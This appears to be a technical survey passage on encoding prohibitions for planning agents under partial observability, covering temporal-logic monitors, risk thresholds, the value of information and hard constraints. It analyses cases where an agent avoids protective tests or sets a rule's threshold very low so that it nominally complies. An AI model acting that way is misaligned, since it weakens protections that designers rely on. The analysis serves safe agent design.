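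Li and colleagues got their best results by predicting the machine state from the whole history, which accounts for links between repeated readings. In all four of their test environments, this method performed nearly as well as an agent with perfect event labels. In the digging task, it was enough for the robot to update its estimate only the first time it dug in a cell. For the other three tasks, they trained neural networks on 2,000 episodes per task, labelled with the true machine states. A designer may not have such labels for real violations.

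In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) learn the machine itself from noisy event labels, without true labels for individual events. They use the separate update despite its faults. In a grid of 108 cells with two coffee machines, a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time raises the probability of coffee to only 0.65 when it fires, because coffee is rare. If the agent stays in the same cell for two more steps and gets the same reading, its estimate rises to 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. They report that this error made little difference in their experiments.

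One of their tests suggests that it could matter more for a permanent "violated" state. When all the relevant sensors were noisy, the correct hand-written machine did worse than the learned one because small false probabilities accumulated in its final state at every step and sometimes ended the episode early. A permanent "violated" state would accumulate false probability in the same way. With sensors that were 80% reliable, their agents handled sequences of up to three events, did worse at four and mostly failed at five. They attribute this to a shortage of clean examples for learning the machine, which a designer who writes the monitor by hand would not need.

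### From temporal logic to monitors

Writing a monitor by hand is easy for one short sequence, but designers often prefer to state norms as formulas and let software build the automaton. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators such as "next" (○), "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" to ordinary propositional logic. The eavesdropping norm becomes

$$\Box\,\neg(\text{listen} \wedge \bigcirc\,\text{listen} \wedge \bigcirc\bigcirc\,\text{open left})$$

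One way to build the monitor is to rewrite the formula after each step into what must hold from then on. After one listen, the original formula must still hold, and the agent must also not "listen, then open left". After two, the agent also must not open left at the next step. A third listen leaves these requirements unchanged, so no new state is needed. Opening the left room at that point makes the formula false, and opening the right room restores the original. The four distinct formulas are the four states in the table.

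*On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) applies this rewriting to facts the agent cannot observe, using a version of LTL that describes finite sequences. It rewrites the formula once for each possible combination of the unobserved facts and requires all the results to hold. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, describes a similar "knowledge monitor", which tracks every system state consistent with the observations and confirms a property only if it holds in all of them. Neither uses probabilities. Since the patient may have swallowed the first dose whatever the cup looks like, requiring every case to satisfy the formula would forbid the second dose whether the probability is 0.923 or 0.364.

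A finite record can show that the agent has violated a prohibition such as "never do this", but not that it has broken "eventually report", since it might still report later. For formulas like the second, the automaton needs a condition on infinite runs. A Büchi automaton accepts a run that visits certain states infinitely often, and a Rabin automaton can also require that the run visit other states only finitely often.

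In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) translate each norm from LTL into a Rabin automaton, for an agent that can observe its state. Their example is a vacuum-cleaning robot that must keep rooms clean, avoid damage, prevent injuries to people, and not talk to people who are speaking. They form the product of each automaton with the robot's decision process, so that a state *(s, q)* combines the process state *s* with the automaton state *q*. A step from *(s, q)* to *(s′, q′)* keeps its original probability *T(s, a, s′)* if the facts true in *s′* take the automaton from *q* to *q′*, and has probability zero otherwise. Because the robot sees *s′*, it always knows *q′*.

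To plan for a single formula, they look for sets of pairs in which the robot can remain forever while meeting the automaton's condition. The highest probability of obeying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching one of these sets, which a linear program can calculate. If the robot cannot obey all its norms, their method lets it suspend some for a penalty. They leave hidden states to future work.

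### What the product costs

The product has at most |*S*| × |*Q*| states, and each additional norm multiplies this bound by its number of monitor states. Four norms with three monitor states each could make the state space 81 times larger. Kasenberg and Scheutz report that the time and memory their method needs grow exponentially with the number of norms, and that the method soon becomes impractical even for moderately sized sets of norms.

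A single norm can also require a large monitor. The monitor for a fixed sequence needs about as many states as the sequence has steps, but the monitor for "never open left exactly ten steps after a listen" must record which of the last ten actions were listens, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states besides "violated". Deadlines also require clocks, and *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (2026) constructs only the parts of the product that the agent encounters during learning, because the full product may be too large.

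In *Decision Theoretic Norm-Governed Planning*, Gasparini, Norman and colleagues (2016) measured the growth in the number of states for teams of agents that guard a restricted area of sea, each with its own partial view. The task has four norms. Their program adds a record of active and expired norms to each state and generates only combinations that can occur. With two agents and two unauthorized boats, the number of states rose from 223 to 2,128. With a third boat, it rose from 781 to 28,360, a factor of 36. With three agents and two boats, it rose from 1,141 to 8,445, a factor of 7. The extra boat probably added more states than the extra agent because each boat brings its own deadlines to track.

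Tracking is even harder when some of the system's choices have no known probability, a case that Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) study in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*. A monitor must allow for many possible beliefs at once, and they find that its memory use can grow exponentially. They offer a more tractable method that calculates the risk from the observations by model checking, an automated analysis of the system's possible behaviours.

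### Temporal logic objectives in POMDPs

With hidden states, no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy meets a Büchi condition with positive probability. In *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026) instead ask the decidable question of whether a policy based on belief supports can meet the condition with probability one.

They first translate the LTL formula into a type of Büchi automaton and form the product POMDP. They then search for winning supports. A winning support is a set of product states for which a single policy succeeds with probability one from every state in the set. The reward for a belief is the largest probability it gives to any one winning support. If a belief puts 0.5 on states where one policy wins and 0.3 on states where only a different policy wins, the reward is 0.5. The two probabilities can't be added because the agent cannot follow both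 policies and does not know which one it needs. The result is a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the formula.

The planner is a modified version of partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), which searches a tree of simulated histories and represents beliefs by sampled states. At each belief that contains a winning support, the planner can either commit to the policy for that support or keep exploring. In one example, committing immediately guarantees only 0.1, but taking one more action first raises the guarantee to 0.73.

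Zhou and colleagues tested the method on standard problems, including Rock Sample and grid problems. In Rock Sample, a robot must collect a good rock and then reach an exit without sampling a bad rock. In the grid problems, the robot must reach a goal, either once or infinitely often, and never enter a trap.

| Task | States before | Automaton states | States after | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
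| Rock Sample, 4 × 4 | 256 | 4 | 1,024 | 0.453 |
| Rock Sample, 7 × 7 | 784 | 4 | 3,136 | 0.180 |
| Grid 50 × 50, goal once | 2,500 | 3 | 7,500 | 0.334 |
| Grid 50 × 50, goal infinitely often | 2,500 | 2 | 5,000 | 0.530 |
| Grid 120 × 120, goal once | 14,400 | 3 | 43,200 | 0.000 |
| Grid 120 × 120, goal infinitely often | 14,400 | 2 | 28,800 | 0.058 |

Even for the largest product, building the rewards and planning each took just over three minutes on one processor thread. Plan quality is a bigger problem. Any run that reaches the goal infinitely often also reaches it once, so "goal once" should be at least as easy, yet the planner did worse at it on both grids. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the "goal once" automaton, which has three states instead of two and so requires more simulations and a deeper search. A larger monitor can therefore make a planner with a fixed budget worse at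 following the norm.

They also compared their method with earlier ones on a toy problem, where the agent must visit either of two goal states infinitely often and never enter either of two forbidden states. Their planner found a policy that succeeds with probability at least 0.8. An earlier method by Bouton and colleagues calculated a success probability of 1 but never succeeded, because it counted reaching a certain state as success even though that state is good only if the agent can see where it is.

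That policy's remaining 0.2 is the probability of entering a forbidden state. The agent could avoid this risk by taking an action that keeps it in its starting state forever, where it breaks no prohibition. But the formula combines the prohibition with the goal, so staying put counts as complete failure. A planner that maximizes the probability of satisfying the whole formula therefore chooses a policy with a 20% risk of a violation to reach the goal.

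## When is an action forbidden if the agent is unsure of the facts?

With a joint belief over hidden states and monitor states, a planner can calculate how likely an action is to break a norm. Somebody still has to decide which of those probabilities make the action forbidden. Write *ρ(b, a)* for the risk of action *a* at belief *b*:

$$\rho(b,a)=\sum_{s,q} b(s,q)\,\Pr(\text{violation}\mid s,q,a)$$

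A designer can read a prohibition in at least three ways. On the certainty reading, an action is forbidden only if it is sure to break the norm (*ρ* = 1). On the possibility reading, it is forbidden if it might break the norm (*ρ* > 0). Under a probability limit *t*, it is forbidden if its probability of breaking the norm is above the limit (*ρ* > *t*).

When a norm bans a sequence of the agent's own actions, all three readings give the same answer, because the agent knows the monitor's state and the risk is always 0 or 1. They give different answers when the norm depends on hidden facts. For the medicine robot, the probability that a second dose was forbidden was 0.923 after an empty cup and 0.364 otherwise. The certainty reading allows the second dose in both cases, the possibility reading forbids it in both, and a limit of 50% forbids it only after an empty cup.

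In the two-room example, the risk of opening the room that seems empty depends on how many more reports there are of one kind than of the other.

| Lead in reports | Risk | Certainty reading | Possibility reading | 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 1 | 15% | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 2 | 3.0% | allowed | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
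| 3 | 0.55% | allowed | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

Because the reports are noisy, the agent can never be certain whether a room is occupied. The possibility reading therefore forbids it from ever opening a door, and the certainty reading forbids nothing. Only a limit makes the agent listen and then act. A 5% limit reduces the agent's average reward per step from 5 to about 1.9, and a 1% limit reduces it to about 1.1, because the agent spends more time listening.

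The possibility reading works better where observations can shrink the belief support. If the agent had a window that always showed correctly whether a room was empty, it could look first and then open the door without risk. The reading also takes less computation, because a planner can enforce it from supports alone. But the result depends heavily on which probabilities the designer set to exactly zero. If a sensor fails once in a million readings, an action can be forbidden when the model includes that failure but allowed when the designer rounds its probability to zero.

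### Certainty, possibility and thresholds in existing systems

*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) applies the certainty reading to detecting violations after they occur. The monitor watches several agents from outside and sanctions those that break a norm. It describes each moment by the facts it knows to be true or false and treats the rest as unknown.

In their example, three robots move between six offices, and a robot must not enter an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. Robot 1 starts in office *a*, and robots 2 and 3 both move into *a* through corridors without cameras. Both violate the norm, but a monitor that relies only on the moves it observes detects neither violation.

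Criado and Such have the monitor reconstruct the actions it did not observe. For example, robot 3 is known to have started in office *e*, and a camera later records it leaving *a*. Since it had time for only one move in between, it must have gone from *e* to *a* while robot 1 was there. Sometimes the monitor can infer that an agent broke a norm but not which forbidden action it took. Criado and Such call these violations "discovered", and those with a known action "identified". They report that reconstruction significantly increases the number of violations detected.

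Reconstruction works in this example because actions have fixed effects and the monitor is given everyone's starting position. It would establish nothing in the two-room example, where no observation shows whether an opened room was occupied. After 100 openings at a lead of two, the probability of at least one violation is about 95%, but a monitor that reports only certain violations would report none. Requiring certainty may be right for sanctions, where a false accusation does harm, but it makes the monitor's count a poor estimate of how often agents break the norm.

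The doxastic (belief-related) deontic logic of Engesser and Ciabattoni lets a designer specify whether a norm depends on the facts or on what the agent believes. It has one operator for "the agent believes that" and another for "the agent believes it possible that", and either can appear in the condition of a norm. A designer can therefore choose among three versions of the cyclist rule, which forbid moving right (1) if a cyclist is there, (2) if the car believes that one is there, or (3) if the car believes it possible that one is there.

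Agents in this logic always know what they do and don't believe, so a car can always tell whether the two versions about belief apply to it. But beliefs can be false. A car that wrongly believes the lane is clear complies with both versions about belief and still breaks the version about facts. Engesser and Ciabattoni identify conditions under which an agent that minimizes violations according to its beliefs also minimizes actual violations. One condition is that its relevant beliefs are true. The logic has no probabilities, so it cannot express a 5% limit.

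*Belief-State Query Policies for Planning With Preferences Under Partial Observability* (Bramblett and Srivastava, 2024) uses rules that choose actions based on belief-state queries, which test whether the probability of a statement, under the current belief, is above or below a threshold. In the paper's example, a robot on a spaceship has lost communication, and either the robot or the ship is broken. The user would rather risk an unnecessary repair to the robot than to the ship. Under the rules, the robot repairs itself if the probability that it is broken exceeds one threshold. Otherwise, it repairs the ship if the probability that the ship is broken exceeds another.

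The robot, rather than the user, chooses the thresholds that let it reach its goal soonest while following the rules. There are infinitely many possible values, but Bramblett and Srivastava prove that for a fixed number of steps these fall into finitely many regions, and that the expected cost is constant within each. The two-room example shows why, since the agent can reach only certain beliefs, so every limit between 3.1% and 14.9% produces the same behavior.

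This approach suits preferences better than prohibitions. In the spaceship example with 12 steps, one of the two regions where costs were lowest had the robot repairing itself whenever the probability that it was broken exceeded a threshold of 0.16 or less. With so little time, it did best by picking a repair station and going there regardless of what it observed. The user had asked for a "high" likelihood, and the robot satisfied the rule by setting "high" very low. If a threshold is supposed to protect somebody, the designer has to set it rather than leave it to the agent.

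### Limits on single actions and limits on whole plans

A limit on each action does not limit the risk of a whole course of conduct. In the two-room example, the occupant moves at random after every opening, so the agent's errors are independent. If it opens ten rooms at a risk of 3.0% each, the probability of at least one violation is

$$1-(1-0.030)^{10}\approx 0.26$$

Every one of these openings complies with the 5% limit. An agent that continues indefinitely is certain to break the norm eventually.

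The designer could instead limit the total risk of a plan. Suppose the limit is 5% over ten openings. Waiting for a lead of three before each opening gives a total risk of 5.3%, which is slightly too high, but waiting for a lead of four before one of them lowers the total to 4.9%. A limit on the whole plan lets the agent take more risk on some actions and less on others, which is useful when the actions differ in value.

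The total risk can stay small even if the number of openings is unlimited. Suppose the agent waits for a lead of three reports before its first opening, four before its second, five before its third, and so on. Each extra report cuts the risk to less than a fifth of its previous value, so the total stays below 0.7% however long the agent continues. The drawback is that the agent listens for longer and longer between openings.

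The effect of a limit on single actions also depends on what the designer counts as one action. If the model had a single action for "carry out ten openings, each at a lead of two", a 5% limit would forbid it because its risk is 26%, even though the agent is allowed to carry out the same ten openings one at a time. A limit of 5% per action is also much looser for a robot that chooses an action ten times a second than for one that chooses once a minute.

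### Two skiers

Moral philosophers have encountered the same problem. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used it to argue against absolute prohibitions, which hold however much good an action would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* sets out their central case. Two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who threatens it. The absolutist theory in this case requires killing a culpable attacker in defence of others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who poses a threat innocently. The person with the rifle doesn't know whether either skier realizes what is about to happen.

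The argument has five premises:

1. Some kinds of action are wrong whatever good they would do.
2. People are often unsure whether an action is of such a kind, and a moral theory must tell them what to do then.
3. The theory can't forbid every action that might be of the kind, because that would rule out almost everything, or only those certain to be, because that would rule out almost nothing. It therefore needs a limit *t*.
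4. Two independent actions can each have a risk below *t* and a combined risk above *t*.
5. If each of two actions is right whether or not the agent also does the other, then it is right to do both.

Suppose the limit is 5% and each skier has a 3% probability of being innocent. Shooting either one is then allowed, and perhaps required. But the probability that at least one is innocent is 5.9%, so shooting both is forbidden. This contradicts the fifth premise, and Jackson and Smith conclude that the absolutist has no acceptable way to deal with risk.

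Huemer (2010) explains in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* why the fifth premise includes the words "whether or not". A bomb disposal officer might be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either of two wires, but would set it off by cutting both. Cutting one wire changes what cutting the other will do, whereas shooting one skier doesn't affect whether the other is innocent.

Several replies try to keep the limit but change what it applies to. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, apply the limit to each potential victim separately, arguing that a prohibition on killing rests on what an individual is entitled to object to. On this view, shooting both skiers is allowed because neither faces more than a 3% risk of being killed while innocent.

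Huemer objects that the original problem returns when two actions threaten the same person, and that the reply has perverse results in other cases. Suppose the limit is 10% and a soldier can end a just war in one of two ways. Shooting the enemy leader's brother carries a 10.1% risk of killing one innocent person. Destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer, is certain to kill a million innocent people but exposes each inhabitant of the ten cities to only a 10% risk. A limit per person forbids the shooting but allows destroying the city.

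Another reply applies the limit to the whole sequence of actions, so that the second shot becomes forbidden once the first has been fired. Huemer tests this on criminal trials. Suppose that courts convict only when the probability of innocence is below a thousandth of the limit. After little more than a thousand convictions at that level of risk, the total risk exceeds the limit and the courts must stop. If each jury counts only its own past verdicts, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence may need a higher standard of proof than another jury. If juries also count each other's verdicts, the required standard rises towards certainty as the trials go on. The two-room agent faces the same kind of rising standard when it needs one more report before each opening.

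Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, takes the opposite view, that risk should be assessed only for single choices. On this view, if each shot is allowed, the pair is allowed too, whatever their combined risk. Jackson and Smith had anticipated this position with the case of a marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet, so that a single action carries the combined risk. Tarsney answers that the marksman still makes two choices and carries them out with one movement. This reply fails if the marksman cannot shoot the skiers separately. The single shot is then forbidden, although it would have been allowed if separate shots had also been available. Tarsney accepts this as a drawback of the view.

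Tarsney also addresses the complaint that any particular limit is arbitrary. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint a house today, but would enjoy a football match more. An absolutist ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as keeping a promise, enjoying the match without breaking a promise, painting when you hadn't promised to, and breaking a promise. If the probability that you promised is at least 0.5, painting is at least as likely as the match to produce an outcome of any given rank or better, and more likely for some ranks. Choosing the match would then be irrational, however much the outcomes differ in value.

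This gives a principled limit of 50%. If you are also unsure how much you would enjoy the match, the limit can fall, and in one of Tarsney's examples it is 40%. Both figures are far too high for serious harms, as Tarsney recognizes in the case of a judge who might be punishing an innocent person. They are the highest risks that any absolutist could accept, and it remains open whether a stricter limit has its own justification.

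Huemer gives up the first premise. If breaking a rule for certain has a large but finite weight *W*, a probability *p* of breaking it has weight *pW*, and no limit on *p* is needed. A POMDP designer can put this penalty in the reward function. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proposal by Lazar and Lee-Stronach, and by Black, that keeps more of the absolutist view. Suppose the value of saving lives, however many, can never exceed 100, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Then no number of lives saved justifies a certain killing, but saving enough lives can justify a risk of killing of up to 10%.

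Planning agents with discounted rewards already have such a ceiling. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two-room agent's total reward before penalties always lies between −20 and 200. A penalty above 220 therefore outweighs anything the agent could gain from an action that is certain to violate the norm, but a small enough risk of violation may still be worth taking.

Jackson and Smith's argument shows that the same number cannot serve as the limit both for single actions and for their combinations. This is less damaging for someone designing an agent than for an absolutist, because a designer can choose a limit to suit the task, while a moral theory may need to specify which limit is correct. Each choice has a drawback, as the objections to the replies show. Limits on single actions let risk accumulate, limits on sequences become stricter as the agent acts more, and limits per person don't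 account for how many people are at risk.

### Does the agent gain by not looking?

An ordinary planning agent never loses by receiving free information. *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of an artificial intelligence textbook, gives the usual reason, that the agent can ignore what it learns. This reason can fail under a limit on risk, because a new observation changes the agent's belief and so changes what it is allowed to do.

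Suppose the limit is 20% and the agent has one chance to open a room that has a 15% probability of being occupied. The two-room agent is in this position after a single report. To isolate the effect of the norm, let opening the room bring a reward of 10 whether or not anyone is inside. If the agent opens the room immediately, the risk is within the limit and it receives 10.

Suppose the agent can first take a test that is right 85% of the time and doesn't reduce its reward. The test raises an alarm with probability 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255. An alarm raises the risk to 50%, which makes opening the room forbidden. If there is no alarm, which has probability 0.745, the risk falls to 3.0% and the agent opens the room. Its expected reward is therefore 7.45 with the test and 10 without it, so it would give up as much as 2.55 to avoid taking the test.

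The size of the loss depends on the accuracy of the test.

| Accuracy of test | Probability of alarm | Risk after alarm | Expected reward | Probability of breaking the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no test | – | – | 10 | 15% |
| 55% | 46.5% | 17.7% | 10 | 15% |
| 60% | 43% | 20.9% | 5.7 | 6% |
| 85% | 25.5% | 50% | 7.45 | 2.25% |
| 100% | 15% | 100% | 8.5 | 0% |

Every test that changes what the agent does makes violations rarer but lowers its reward, so an agent that plans for reward under this limit avoids exactly the tests that would protect the occupant. A poor test can lower its reward more than a perfect one. At 60% accuracy, most alarms are false, but each one still raises the risk just above the limit and stops the agent.

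Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, explain this through the shape of the value function. An observation replaces the current belief with one of several others whose probability-weighted average is the current belief. Without a limit, the best expected reward is the maximum of several linear functions, which is convex, so its average over the later beliefs is at least its value at the current one. A limit makes the function drop abruptly, so it is no longer convex. In the example, the value is 10 for risks up to 20% and 0 above, so an observation that moves the risk from 15% to either 3.0% or 50% lowers the expected value below 10.

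Pozzi and colleagues also point out that no reward function can reproduce such a limit. A designer can ban an action in a particular state by giving it an infinite penalty there, but this limit depends on the agent's belief, while rewards depend only on states and actions. In a related result, *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information can harm an agent that works with a set of possible probability distributions, if the rules exclude policies that take the same action regardless of the signal.

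Operations researchers found decades ago that information can have negative value in chance-constrained programming, a method of optimization in which some constraints need to hold only with a given probability. For an ordinary decision-maker, the expected value of perfect information is at least that of sample information, and neither is negative. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which both were negative and perfect information was the worse of the two. The same ordering can occur in the room example. A test that never gives a false alarm but detects an occupant only 40% of the time has a value of −0.6 to the agent, while a perfect test has a value of −1.5.

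Blau's example started a long dispute. *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* criticized Blau for drawing wide conclusions about Bayesian and classical statistics without developing them. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* went further than Blau and called the whole method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Jagannathan later recast such problems with a utility function, and the value of information was no longer negative.

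LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, objected that the recast problem was not equivalent to the original, so recasting it did not refute Blau. Jagannathan (1987), in *Response*, offered a counterexample to a result LaValle had relied on. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*, used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming. The calculation for the room supports LaValle's general point. Replacing a limit with a utility function can remove the anomaly, but it also changes the problem the agent has to solve.

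The incentive also exists outside mathematics. Pozzi and colleagues compare it to the legal distinction between negligence and recklessness. Recklessness requires knowledge of the risk and usually carries the heavier penalty, so people may prefer not to know. They also cite an environmental clean-up project that took few field samples, to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model that had predicted success.

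Li and Pozzi (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints*, extend the analysis to POMDPs. They prove that whenever a policy's expected cost is not a concave function of belief, some free signal does harm at some belief. In their example, a machine part may be intact, damaged or failed. Its owner pays 1 for a failure and 0.5 for a repair, but the repair's cost to society is only 0.25. A regulation therefore requires a repair whenever the probability of damage exceeds 35%, while the owner would prefer to wait until about 60%. Just below 35%, one free sensor reading raises the owner's expected cost by about 0.08.

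The limit can also make information worth too much. If the room's risk is 21%, opening it is forbidden and the agent earns nothing. Suppose the agent can run a test that is right only 55% of the time. The test gives the all-clear with probability 0.53, which lowers the risk to 17.9% and permits the agent to open the room. The test is therefore worth 5.3 to the agent. Li and Pozzi find the same effect just above their repair threshold.

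The threshold could also depend on the sensor. If the owner will always have readings from a noisy sensor, the best threshold for society rises from 35% to 44%, and with a more precise sensor it rises to 52%. These thresholds give owners less reason to avoid information because they are closer to what owners would choose themselves. The improvement therefore depends on society being better off with the looser rule.

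In the room example, limiting the total risk of the plan, as judged at the start, removes the agent's incentive to avoid the test. The plan "take the test, then open the room whatever the result" has a total risk of 0.255 × 0.5 + 0.745 × 0.030, or 15%, the same as without the test. This is within the 20% limit, so the agent still earns 10. However, it opens the room even after an alarm, when the risk is 50%, because the designer approved the plan before anyone knew the result. If the designer instead applies a fresh 20% limit to the rest of the plan after each observation, the agent may not open the room after an alarm, and it again has an incentive to avoid the test.

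A designer who wants the agent to take the test and act on the result could make the test itself obligatory. Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic could express that duty, though it cannot express a duty to hold a particular belief. Penalizing the violation itself also works. With a penalty of 50, opening the room is worthwhile only if the risk is below 20%, the same cut-off as before. At a 15% risk, opening the room at once is now worth 10 − 50 × 0.15 = 2.5, while taking the test first and opening only if there is no alarm is worth 6.3. The agent would now give up as much as 3.8 in reward to take the test, whereas before it gave up reward to avoid it. But if the reward for opening the room rose to 30, the agent would accept a risk of up to 60%.

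## How is a prohibition built into planning as a hard constraint?

A hard constraint changes the Bellman equation in only one place, the set of actions over which it takes the maximum:

$$V(b) = \max_{a\,\in\,\mathrm{Allow}(U)} \Big[ \sum_{s} b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid a,b)\, V(b_{a,o}) \Big]$$

Here *U* is the support of the belief *b*, and Allow(*U*) is the set of actions lawful for an agent with that support. Each hidden state *s* now includes the monitor's state, so the equation covers bans on sequences as well as norms that depend on hidden facts. The constraint requires the probability of a violation to be exactly zero, which is the possibility reading of a prohibition; limits above zero need other methods.

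The planner has to work out Allow(*U*) before it can use the equation, and this is the hard part.

### Why blocking the forbidden act is not enough

Suppose the two-room agent starts in a hall with a window that always shows which room is occupied. Listening gives a reward of −1, looking through the window gives −4, and entering a corridor gives 0. Once in the corridor, the agent must immediately open the left or the right room, which ends the task. Opening the empty room gives a reward of 10. The occupant does not move, and rewards are not discounted.

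An agent that maximizes only reward listens once, enters the corridor and opens the room that seems empty. Its expected reward is 7.5, and it breaks the norm 15% of the time. If the designer only prohibits opening a room that might be occupied, the agent can still listen once and enter the corridor, since neither action breaks the norm. But then it has no permitted action left, because either room might be occupied.

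The planner therefore has to rule out entering the corridor until the agent knows where the occupant is. The best plan that obeys the norm is to look, enter and open the empty room, for a total reward of 6. The norm lowers the agent's expected reward by 1.5.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address the same problem for agents that can observe their state. They want to infer from people's behavior which constraints those people are following, so they need to predict what a constrained agent would do. They delete the forbidden actions, then repeatedly delete any action that leads to a state with no actions left. Their rule applies to actions with deterministic outcomes, and they note that random outcomes allow several interpretations. If violations must have probability zero, the planner has to delete any action that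 might lead to a state with no actions left.

### Finding the winning region

With hidden states, the planner applies this procedure to belief supports. After action *a* and observation *o*, the support *U* becomes

$$U_{a,o}=\{\,s' : O(s',a,o)>0 \text{ and } T(s,a,s')>0 \text{ for some } s\in U\,\}$$

This is the belief update without the probabilities. The agent lists every state it could have moved to, then removes those that could not have produced the observation.

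If the norm only requires the agent to avoid forbidden states, the planner finds the winning region as follows:

1. List the supports the agent can reach, and discard those that contain a forbidden state.
2. Check each remaining support for an action whose every possible outcome is also a remaining support. Discard the support if it has no such action.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass discards nothing.

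The procedure ends because there are finitely many supports. It discards a support only if every action there could lead to one already discarded, so no lawful policy starts from a discarded support. Each remaining support *U* has at least one action that is certain to keep the agent within the remaining supports, and Allow(*U*) is the set of these actions.

In the example, the forbidden states are those in which the monitor is at "violated". If the agent opens a room without knowing where the occupant is, its new support contains both "done" and "violated", so the planner discards that support in step 1. On the first pass of step 2, the planner discards "in the corridor, occupant in either room", because opening either room leads to the support discarded in step 1. On the second pass, it removes the action of entering the corridor from "in the hall, occupant in either room" but leaves listening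 and looking. Nothing else changes, so the procedure stops.

In *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs*, Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014) define allowed actions in this way for agents that must reach a target with probability one. They prove that a successful policy can never take any other action. If it did, there would be a positive probability that the agent receives an observation that leaves it outside the winning region, where no policy is sure to succeed.

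### Why only the support matters

If a policy starting in state *s* breaks the norm with probability *p(s)*, then from belief *b* it breaks the norm with probability Σ *b(s)p(s)*. None of these terms can be negative, so the sum is zero only if *p(s)* is zero for every state in the support of *b*. The sizes of the nonzero probabilities *b(s)* make no difference. The same argument applies to reaching a goal with probability one, since a weighted average of probabilities is one only if every probability with nonzero weight is one.

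The transition probabilities also don't matter, except for which ones are zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses this to protect a learning agent with a shield, a separate component that requires only information about which transitions are possible.

As a result, the value function can jump. In the hall, an agent that is certain the occupant is on the left can enter at once and earn 10, but an agent that is 99.5% sure still has to look through the window, so it can expect to earn only 6. More listening cannot remove this difference. An exact planner can handle the jump by keeping a separate set of linear functions for each support, just as it can for each monitor state.

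Junges and colleagues show that if a support is winning, so is every smaller support within it. A test that uses no resources and leaves the hidden state unchanged cannot add states to the support, so every lawful plan remains lawful after the test. Unlike an agent with a 20% limit on risk, this agent therefore never gains by skipping such a test.

### Avoiding and reaching

An avoid-only specification requires the agent to stay out of forbidden states, which it can often do without doing anything useful. A reach-avoid specification also requires the agent to reach a goal with probability one.

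For a reach-avoid specification, the planner also discards any support from which no sequence of allowed actions and possible observations leads to the goal. This may leave other supports without an allowed action, so the planner discards those too and repeats both steps until there is nothing left to discard. Junges and colleagues count the goal as reached only if every state in the support is a goal state, so the agent has to know that it has arrived.

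The table shows what the agent may do at the start under three versions of the example, where the goal is to open an empty room.

| Version | Allowed at the start, avoid-only | Allowed at the start, reach-avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Window; agent must open a room once in the corridor | listen, look | listen, look |
| Window; agent can also listen in the corridor | listen, look, enter | listen, look |
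| No window; agent must open a room once in the corridor | listen | none: no lawful policy exists |

In the second version, an agent that enters the corridor too early can comply with the avoid-only specification by listening there forever. Under the reach-avoid specification, the corridor is a dead end for an agent that does not know where the occupant is.

A requirement to reach the goal with probability one still allows for bad luck along the way. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first leads to the target or to a permanent failure, with equal probability. The second leads to the target half of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Only the second is allowed, because an agent that keeps repeating it fails *n* times in a row with probability 2^−*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

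Restricting the agent to allowed actions does not guarantee that it reaches the goal. Listening is always allowed in the hall, so an agent rewarded for listening might listen forever. Chatterjee and colleagues avoid this by giving every step before the target an undiscounted cost of at least 1. Any policy that might never reach the target then has an infinite expected cost, so an agent that minimizes cost has to make progress. They also prove that if costs can be negative, so that some steps earn a reward, no algorithm can even approximate the best achievable cost in general.

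### The cost of certainty

A POMDP with *n* states can have up to 2^*n* − 1 supports, so the procedure can take exponential time. Deciding whether a winning policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Some problems in that class provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either.

A policy that is certain to comply may also need a lot of memory and time. In a family of POMDPs that Chatterjee and colleagues constructed, the agent is in one of several loops of hidden states and cannot tell which. Trying to leave from any state except the last one in its loop is a permanent failure. Every step, including the one that tries to leave, has a 50% chance of sending the agent back to the start. With loops of 2, 3 and 5 states, the whole problem has only 13 states, but the agent can be sure it is in a last state only when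 it reaches the 30th state in a row, because 30 is the smallest number divisible by 2, 3 and 5. It therefore has to count to 30 and take 30 steps in a row without being sent back, which takes over a billion attempts on average.

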